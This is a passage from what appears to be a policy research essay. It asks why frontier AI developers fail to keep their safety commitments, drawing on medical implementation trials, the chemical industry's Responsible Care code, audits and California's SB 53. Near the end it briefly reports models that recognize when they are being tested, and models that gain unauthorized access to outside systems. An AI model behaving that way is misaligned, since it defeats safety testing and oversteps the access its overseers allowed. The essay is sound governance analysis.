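Tailored strategies had an odds ratio of 1.49 compared with untailored ones but, oddly, only 1.34 compared with no strategy at all. The two figures come from different sets of trials and their margins of error overlap, so the safest conclusion is that tailoring probably helps slightly. A developer that correctly identifies a barrier still can't be sure that its chosen remedy will remove it.

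Most of these trials tested ways to get clinicians to do something, whereas many safety commitments require people not to do something, such as grade a model's chain of thought. The evidence on getting people to stop doing something is more limited. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, a review of ways to reduce care that does little good, found that audit and feedback may reduce it slightly. The certainty of that evidence was low, and in a new setting audit and feedback could plausibly increase such care.

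### The Michigan intensive care program

After one surgical unit at Johns Hopkins eliminated its catheter infections, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) tried the same approach across Michigan in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*. They invited every hospital in the state with an adult intensive care unit, and 103 units, most of them in Michigan, reported data.

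The researchers chose the familiar precautions of hand washing, sterile barriers, skin antiseptic (chlorhexidine) and prompt removal, and a fifth, avoiding the groin as an insertion site. They then did several things to get these used:

1. Each unit named at least one doctor and one nurse as leaders. The researchers trained them through conference calls every other week, coaching, and statewide meetings twice a year.
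2. The researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 13 of 67 hospitals included it in the kits for inserting catheters. Six weeks after the letter, 56 stocked it.
3. The units used the same training, supply cart, checklist and daily review of catheters as Johns Hopkins. Staff again stopped colleagues who skipped a precaution, except in emergencies.
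4. Infection-control specialists at each hospital counted infections using a national definition. The teams received the number every month and the rate every quarter.

The units averaged 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days before the program, 2.3 in the first three months afterwards, and 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months and stayed there. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Pronovost and colleagues estimated a reduction of 66 percent. That is about ten times the typical gain from feedback or reminders alone, although that gain is measured in compliance rather than infections.

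The program did not randomly assign units, because all of them wanted to take part and choose their own starting date. Almost half supplied no data from before the program, mostly because they started right away. The units were also introducing other safety measures at the time, including a daily goals sheet for each patient and a program to improve safety culture. The study therefore can't show how much of the fall the five precautions caused, or which of the supporting steps mattered.

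Later evidence makes it more likely that the program worked. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomized trial in another setting, where infections fell faster in hospitals that used the program than in those that did not.

### Why England's version added less

England tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 with a program called Matching Michigan, which covered more than 200 intensive care units. The final rate was 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan's. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60 percent fall in adult units, though units varied a good deal in how they detected and reported infections.

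The intensive care units joined the program in four groups, and infections fell just as fast in the units still waiting to join as in those that had joined. Infections that patients had acquired outside intensive care, which the program did not target, also fell as fast. So it is unclear whether the program added anything to an improvement that was already under way, although without a comparison group it would have looked like a great success.

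Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing intensive care units and interviewed 98 staff. Of the 17 participating units they studied, one transformed its practices in response to the program, five strengthened work they had already begun, and 11 changed little. The precautions were much the same as in Michigan, but the programs differed in other ways:

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
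| Who led it | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| The precautions | A new checklist for the units | Government policy since 2007 |
| Contact between units | Workshops for everyone every six months, with regular calls | Two training events for each group, then poorly attended webinars |
| Who reported infections | Infection-control staff independent of the unit | Each unit chose its own method |

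English staff had already been through years of infection targets that many considered harsh. One senior doctor said the new program "was dumped on top of us from above". Some staff suspected that the government would use their data to shame them, although the organizers had promised otherwise.

In a 2011 analysis, Dixon-Woods and others proposed six reasons for Michigan's success. Units wanted to keep up with their peers, and frequent contact made those peers visible. The program felt like a grassroots movement against a problem that staff could solve. Its parts built commitment in different ways, and regular data on infections showed which units were falling behind. The organizers mostly relied on persuasion but occasionally threatened sanctions. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* presents this analysis as a correction to the myth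 that a simple checklist was responsible.

The explanation is plausible, but it was developed after the result was known. England's experience is consistent with it but doesn't prove it, because the English program also had less room for improvement. Nobody has tested the effect of the peer meetings by running the same program with and without them.

For AI developers, the comparison suggests that it matters how a commitment reaches the engineers. If they see the White House agreement of September 2026 as one more demand from above, they may comply with as little enthusiasm as the English doctors did. An approach closer to Michigan's would have safety staff from all the developers meet regularly to compare failure rates that someone else had counted. This would be harder for developers than it was for hospitals, because developers compete with one another and could face penalties for what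 they disclose.

### Automated checks that block a run or release

An automated check can stop work until someone fixes the problem, whereas a reminder leaves the decision to a person. Software could inspect the setup of a training run and block it from starting if the reward function has access to the model's chain of thought. Before a release, it could check that a test of that exact version of the model has been completed.

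OpenAI has part of such a system. Its automatic scanner found chain-of-thought errors in past training runs, which is good evidence that software can detect this kind of fault. It is weaker evidence that software can prevent the fault, because the runs had already finished. OpenAI's rule on pausing after its most severe alerts is closer to a block, but people still have to carry out the pause. The company has not published a comparison of how often commitments failed before and after it introduced these measures. No frontier developer appears to have disclosed whether its release software would block the release of an untested model.

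False alarms could make an otherwise good check less effective. Suppose a developer starts 1,000 training runs in a year and 20 of them break a rule. A check catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly stops 5 percent of the other 980, which is 49 runs. Engineers would learn that about three in four of the 67 stops were mistakes and start looking for ways around the check. Medicine has a similar problem with alert fatigue, but only 17 of the 122 reminder trials took it into account.

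A company will also need exceptions, for example to release an urgent security fix. Michigan's staff didn't stop colleagues in emergencies. The company could allow an override if a named person records a reason. Requiring a reason seemed to make reminders to doctors work better. The company could also use the records to check whether exceptions were becoming routine.

A release check works best for rules that can be checked with a yes-or-no question. It can confirm that a test result exists, but not that the test was done carefully.

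### Named owners

If a commitment has no named owner, each team can reasonably assume that another is handling it.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies' frameworks described a related role, a senior executive in charge of managing risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent for describing one. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 percent each for mentioning something similar, and the other eight companies scored zero. Most frameworks also leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Some companies may have assigned these responsibilities without saying so publicly.

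There is no evidence on how much it helps for a commitment to have an owner at an AI developer. In Michigan, a doctor and a nurse led the work in every unit, and they knew the people they were trying to persuade. An executive with a company-wide title may be too far from the work to know those people. A developer could give each commitment an owner with the authority to delay a launch, and make sure each team has someone who knows what the commitment requires of that team. The owner also needs a deputy, so that the work continues after a resignation or reorganization.

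### Internal audit and reports of non-compliance

An internal audit team checks samples of the company's work against its commitments and reports its findings to the board. To be independent, the team can't report to an executive whose launch it might delay. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, but the signatories of the White House agreement have since promised to set up teams that check their safety controls.

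Trials of audit and feedback provide only limited support for internal audits that report to the board, because the clinicians whose work was audited in those trials also received the results. If an internal auditor tells the board that a team has skipped its tests and the team never hears about it, the company has done the audit without the feedback. The report may still help by prompting the board to act, but that is a different mechanism.

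Auditors also need to check whether the controls work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organizations that had reported on how they manage AI risk. Few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Other studies found that even leading developers often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Without such a system, a company could have an incident and never check which commitment should have prevented it.

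Reports of non-compliance record failures that audits, automated checks or employees have found. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic promised to investigate possible breaches, document how it corrected them, and tell the board about serious cases and overall trends. Its admission about the late tests in 2024 shows that such reports can cover small failures as well as large ones.

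Nobody has measured whether publishing reports of breached commitments reduces later breaches. A developer that publishes ten breaches looks worse than one that never checked for any. A rise in reported breaches may also reflect better detection rather than more breaches. Regular audits of random samples would help distinguish between these explanations, since they don't depend on how willing staff are to report.

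### Protected channels for staff

A protected channel lets employees report a problem without going through their manager, and the company may not punish them for using it. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic promised a way to report possible breaches anonymously and a route to the board for reports about the officer in charge of the policy.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to have a channel through which employees responsible for managing the most serious risks can anonymously report certain dangers and breaches of the law. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law also prohibits retaliation.

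Anonymous reporting protects employees less in a small team. If only four people knew that a test hadn't run, a manager can guess who reported it. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline, as in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees.

When a warning reaches executives, the company needs a rule about what happens next, such as a written answer within a week and an automatic referral to the board if the executives decline to act. A reporting channel would not necessarily have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring, since their message did reach the executives.

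### External auditing

An outside auditor has less to lose from an embarrassing finding than an employee does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes thorough outside audits, in which auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

To do this, auditors would need information that the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues list the inner workings of models, training processes, records of decisions and of how the company divides up its computing power, and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board and executives would get the full report, and the public would get a summary.

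The audit would cover the whole organization, not just one model. Suppose a company has promised to test every model before internal deployment. An auditor who examines only the model provided can't discover another that the company never tested. With the company's computing records, the auditor can also look for large training runs that don't match any model on the test list.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves.

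| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly whether particular systems have certain properties, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | More about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
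| 3 | More still, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

A clean report at level 1 therefore does not rule out that the company is hiding something. Findings can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. They also want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

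An auditor's independence is in question if the company being audited chooses and pays it. The proposal calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, for waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and for standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a lenient firm. It also calls for a separate body to audit the auditors. These rules would address much of Desai's complaint that the White House agreement doesn't define an independent assessor. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in increasing demand for outside scrutiny.

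By September 2026, several industry leaders supported closer outside scrutiny. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted such evaluators to have "employee-like access" and to check whether companies follow their commitments. An embedded evaluator could notice a skipped test in time for it to be run, but might also grow reluctant to criticize the people they work with every day.

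Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behavior by themselves. Bogen thinks they also need measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix the problems found. The surgical checklists in Ontario support this concern, since hospitals there reported nearly perfect use but patient outcomes improved little. It is still unknown how much external audits improve compliance at AI developers.

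### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

A company that breaks a voluntary framework faces few consequences unless customers, employees or the press react. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks, which must also cover internal deployment, and lets the state's attorney general seek a fine for each violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

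A commitment under SB 53 therefore now concerns the company's lawyers as well as its safety team, and the lawyers have a reason to ask who is carrying it out and where the records are. But Stelling and colleagues point out that the law is still unclear on what counts as a violation, and a vague promise is hard to enforce both in court and inside a company.

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. Signing is optional, but the Act's duties apply either way. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be about $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation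 in California.

There is little enforcement to learn from. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating the California law, but neither accusation is known to have led to a penalty. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act only in August 2026, and no fine against a frontier developer appears to be public. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to say whether the new rules would achieve their aims.

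If the law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, they may promise less. A lawyer who reads "we will test every model" might change it to "we may test models where appropriate". The company could then comply while doing less, and its engineers would have a vaguer rule to follow. OpenAI hedges its use of risk tiers in much the same way in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly for the California law.

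This is a serious objection, but the evidence for it is thin. Companies were already hedging before SB 53 took effect, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in their 2025 revisions. Researchers could test whether the law increased hedging by counting the firm promises in each framework before and after January 2026, and comparing developers that the law covers with those it doesn't.

The size of the fine also matters. Suppose a company can avoid a two-week delay worth $50 million by skipping a test, and has a 50 percent chance of paying the maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine is $500,000, or 1 percent of what the company saves. That won't deter a company that cares only about money, but it also gives the company little reason to weaken its framework, since breaking the promise costs so little. Larger fines would create more pressure both to comply and to promise less. Bad publicity and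 legal fees could have the same effects.

Lawmakers can reduce the second effect by setting a minimum for what companies must promise in their frameworks. The EU Code does more of this than SB 53, which lists subjects a framework has to cover but mostly lets companies decide how strict to be. But with a minimum, regulators may require a test that later turns out not to work.

### Matching strategies to barriers

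The matches in this table are inferred from the barriers found at AI developers and the evidence from medicine. "Partly tested" means a developer has published some result from using the strategy, but no developer has compared compliance with and without it.

| Barrier | Strategy that might help | Evidence from medicine | Tested at AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature tests | Try the tests on models with known faults | No close equivalent | Partly tested: Anthropic found a gap in its alignment audit this way |
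| Unclear trigger for new tests | Rewrite the rule with a measurable trigger | Doctors follow specific advice more often, but no trial shows that rewriting helps | No |
| Releases weeks apart | Block untested releases and add testing staff | Indirect: reminders worked better when doctors had to justify ignoring them | No |
| Rivals' releases | Laws that bind all developers | None | Too early to tell |
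| Many teams building environments | Scan every environment before training | Reminders raised compliance by 5.8 points | Partly tested: OpenAI's scanner found faults in past runs |
| Code written largely by AI | Put the commitment in the agents' instructions and check their code automatically | None | No |
| Warnings that don't reach the right people | Send alerts to several teams and report breaches to the board | Michigan's units received regular data, as part of a larger package | OpenAI has changed its alerts, with no published effect |
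| Work without authority | Name an owner who can delay a launch | Michigan's staff could stop a procedure, as part of a larger package | No |
| Rewards for shipping | Give team leads feedback on compliance and count it in promotions | Feedback raised compliance by 6.2 points; the trials did not test promotions | No |
| Personal risk for those who object | Protected channels with a duty to respond | None | In use, with no published effect |

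A developer could test some of these matches without waiting for outside researchers. It could introduce a new check in a few teams at a time, in random order, and compare them with the teams that don't have it yet. In the English program, this method showed that infections were falling anyway.

The number of cases limits how small an effect such a test could detect. If teams currently follow a rule 60 percent of the time and a change raised that to 66 percent, about the gain that feedback and reminders achieved in medicine, a developer would need roughly 1,000 cases in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. It would need more if cases from the same team resembled one another. No company releases that many models, but one might build that many training environments. Detecting a rise from 60 to 90 percent would take only about 30 cases in each group, so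 even a small trial could show whether an automatic block works much better than a reminder.

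## Is the gap a failure of implementation or of will?

Checklists, named owners and audits can help a company that wants to keep its commitments, but perhaps AI developers don't want to. A company might publish a commitment to reassure governments, customers and recruits without intending to delay a launch to keep it. In that case, better implementation would not address the cause of the gap, and could do harm by making an empty promise look credible.

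### Policies that organizations adopt for show

Sociologists have studied this possibility for almost 50 years. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organizations adopt formal policies because society expects them to. A school or company with the expected departments and procedures looks legitimate, which helps it attract money and survive, whether or not the procedures improve its work. When the procedures get in the way of the work, the organization can keep them on paper without following them in daily practice. This is called decoupling, and Ali and colleagues later found it among AI ethics workers at technology companies.

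Meyer and Rowan describe how organizations keep policy and practice apart by stating their goals vaguely, leaving professionals unsupervised, avoiding data on results, and turning inspection into a ceremony. This is easiest when outsiders can't judge the product. It is much harder to tell whether a school has educated someone than to inspect a car, and the safety of a frontier model is probably hard to judge in the same way.

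A gap between policy and practice is poor evidence that anyone meant to deceive. Meyer and Rowan think staff in these organizations usually assume their colleagues are acting in good faith, and call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". Many employees also work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. So an engineer's sincere concern for safety is poor evidence that a company's policy controls what it does. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, notes that such gaps can also come from structural and cultural barriers, such as unclear mandates.

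Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, describe a different problem, means-ends decoupling, which they consider more common and more consequential. People carry out a policy but it does little for its purpose, as when a developer runs every required test and none can detect the danger. Bromley and Powell warn that when organizations monitor activities whose effects are unclear, they tend to grow more complex, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their main goals.

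A gap between policy and practice can come from deliberate pretense or honest confusion. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressure departed from their policies for different reasons. Managers did so on purpose, depending on how they saw their own interests, where outsiders knew much less than they did. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things, the gap emerged without a plan as managers muddled through. AI developers face both conditions, because outsiders can't see most of their work, and investors, governments and safety advocates want different things from them.

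### A voluntary code in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt its code of more than 100 management practices, in areas such as preventing pollution and accidents. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and in the code's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

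*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, with other chemical companies. It used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity. Companies that polluted more than similar businesses were more likely to join. Members then cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully have advertised large reductions even though the code had apparently not contributed to them.

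Members might have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) also found a bad result, using data up to 2001 and a method that accounted for which companies choose to join. It estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

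The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3 percent reduction. With a different statistical method, the estimate was only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both methods suggest there was one.

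Self-interest may explain why the code did better on accidents. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the losses from American chemical accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Much of the harm from routine emissions, by contrast, falls on other people. If this explanation is right, an AI developer is more likely to keep a promise to protect its model weights, which are valuable to it, than a promise to delay a launch.

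Responsible Care is only one program, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) note that researchers disagree about whether voluntary pollution programs work in general. But Responsible Care resembles the frontier safety frameworks quite closely, since in both cases companies wrote their own targets after losing public trust or because they expected to lose it. Its record is a good reason not to assume that a company that signs a code will change its behavior.

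### What each explanation predicts

If AI developers want to keep their commitments but struggle to do so, their failures should look different from those of companies that don't want to.

| | Failed implementation | Lack of will |
|---|---|---|
| Which commitments fail | Cheap and costly ones alike, with errors scattered across them | Mainly those that are costly to keep |
| Where the wording is vague | Where the science is unsettled | Where a clear rule would force a decision, such as a halt |
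| After someone finds a gap | The company fixes it | The company reinterprets the rule or leaves the gap |
| When a rule is about to bind | The company prepares to comply | The company loosens the rule |

The two explanations make overlapping predictions because commitments that require a company to sacrifice a lot are often also difficult to carry out. The most informative cases are therefore those where a company breaks a commitment that requires little sacrifice or keeps one that requires a lot.

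The accidental grading of chains of thought looks like a failure of implementation. Anthropic and OpenAI had no obvious reason to want these errors, and both disclosed them. OpenAI's two-week training pause is evidence against a general lack of will, although the company had reasons to pause besides its framework.

xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, a week after the company had committed to a limit on lying that the model far exceeded, fits lack of will better. The rule was clear and the test was easy to run, and xAI reinterpreted the rule when it could have withdrawn the model or corrected it.

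The wording of the frameworks also partly supports the critics. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions, including pausing development. Unsettled science could justify a vague threshold for biological risk, but it can't explain why a company doesn't specify who makes the final decision, since developers could borrow such rules from older industries. Stelling and colleagues offer a more innocent interpretation: the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies to develop their own risk management than as promises to outsiders. That is plausible, but companies also present the frameworks to governments and the public as commitments.

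Companies have also retreated as their rules came close to binding. Anthropic made its pledge to pause conditional on rivals shortly before its models might have reached the relevant levels. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If we count every addition as a strengthening, those 230 make up just under half of the changes.

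Zhu also checked whether the companies' summaries of their revisions disclosed these changes. The summaries failed to fully identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. Zhu argues that if staff had simply lost track of the details, they would have overlooked both kinds about equally. Decoupling would lead a company to publicize what it adds and say less about what it loosens. In seven of the eight revisions for which a company had published a summary, the summary fully identified a smaller share of the weakened commitments than of the strengthened ones.

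Zhu doesn't infer that anyone intended to hide the changes, since the people who write the summaries may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. Coding the changes also takes judgment, and only language models checked the coding independently. Still, carelessness alone doesn't easily explain the pattern.

### When both explanations are true

OpenAI's July incident involved failures of both will and implementation. Executives chose to put the release schedule ahead of a warning about poor monitoring. Later, news of the models' message board never reached the leaders of the security response, a failure that could have happened without anyone intending it.

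A company doesn't have a single will. The employees who wrote the warning and their executives wanted different things. If executives understaff a safety team, researchers studying implementation who interview the team will record a lack of resources, which looks like an ordinary barrier. The study could therefore mistake the executives' lack of will for a practical problem within the team.

One way to distinguish a failure of implementation from a failure of will is to offer the company an easy fix. Suppose engineers keep releasing models before the final tests are complete, and an automatic block would take two weeks to build and rarely stop a launch by mistake. A company that wants to keep its commitment should welcome the block. If executives refuse it without a good reason, they probably lack the will to keep the commitment. This test works less well for burdensome fixes, which even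 a sincere company might turn down.

Companies can also make a promise for show and later have to keep it. California's law now lets the state fine large developers that break their own frameworks, whatever their reasons for publishing them.

### Companies that will slow down only if rivals do

A company could sincerely want to limit a risk and still refuse to do so alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this situation with three competing developers. Each would profit from reaching advanced AI first, but a catastrophe would destroy what all of them have at stake. A developer that speeds up therefore gets the full benefit of a better chance of winning but bears only part of the added risk.

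In the model's main scenario, each of the three developers spends half of its computing power on making its AI systems more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one developer cuts that share almost to zero, its rivals slow down somewhat and the chance falls to 57 percent. If a common rule makes all three cut back equally, it falls to 6 percent. One developer cutting back alone achieves about 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

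These numbers are illustrative, since Gan assumes the 75 percent figure and several others. The model explains how a company could sincerely promise to pause and then abandon the promise when its rivals won't do the same. But it doesn't fully excuse such a company, because cutting the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be an enormous benefit, even if a common rule would lower it far more.

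A company that is willing to slow down only if its rivals do too should support rules that bind everyone, whereas a company with no intention of slowing down should oppose them. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown. Endorsing it carries little risk while no binding rule is close to passing, so their private lobbying would be better evidence. The White House agreement of September 2026 doesn't settle the question because it sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

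### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Even if developers want to keep their commitments, the evidence from medicine may not apply to them, partly because few safety commitments have been evaluated in anything like a clinical trial. Testing commitments are a particular concern. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognize when they are being tested. A developer could therefore keep its promise to test a model and still miss a dangerous ability.

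Nobody could find out whether an unproven practice works without records of whether staff carry it out. Some commitments also need less evidence than others. For example, an organization doesn't need a trial to show that employees will find model weights harder to steal if they have no access to them.

Developers also write their own rules, carry them out and judge the results, whereas doctors mostly follow guidelines that other people wrote. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. California now requires large developers to justify material changes to such policies, but they don't need anyone's approval to make them.

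Outside audits could reduce this problem, and Brundage and colleagues propose them partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework". But the chemical industry's Responsible Care program made independent certification compulsory in 2005, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 facilities, found no statistically significant effect on accidents. The study may have missed a modest benefit, but it shows that outside certification doesn't guarantee a large one.

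Another difference is that health researchers can compare hundreds of clinics, while only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks. Trials within a company partly get around this, but they won't help with decisions that a chief executive makes once a year.

Companies may also find it easier to oversee one another when there are few of them. King and Lenox cite research crediting the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute oversaw a small number of companies and was backed by a government regulator. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. However, regulation also protected nuclear companies from much of the competition that AI developers face, so the same arrangement might be harder to maintain in AI.

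Finally, the worst harms from AI may be too rare for counting them to show whether a safety practice works. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a safety practice would halve that chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 13 percent without the practice and 37 percent with it (0.98¹⁰⁰ and 0.99¹⁰⁰). A decade with no catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the practice worked. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could study chemical accidents because they had data on 2,963 plants over 14 years.

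In fields where disasters are rare, regulators often check the process instead. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes an American law that requires facilities with hazardous chemicals to list them, identify how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent it. An inspector can check these steps before anything goes wrong. A regulator could ask an AI developer for a similar list of its most capable models, including those deployed internally, with a plan for each.

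A good plan can still fail to prevent a disaster, so developers also need to count smaller failures that could precede one, such as models gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several of these in 2026. No one has shown that fewer small failures would mean a lower risk of catastrophe, and one kind of failure can become rarer while another gets worse. Under Responsible Care, accidents apparently fell while pollution rose.
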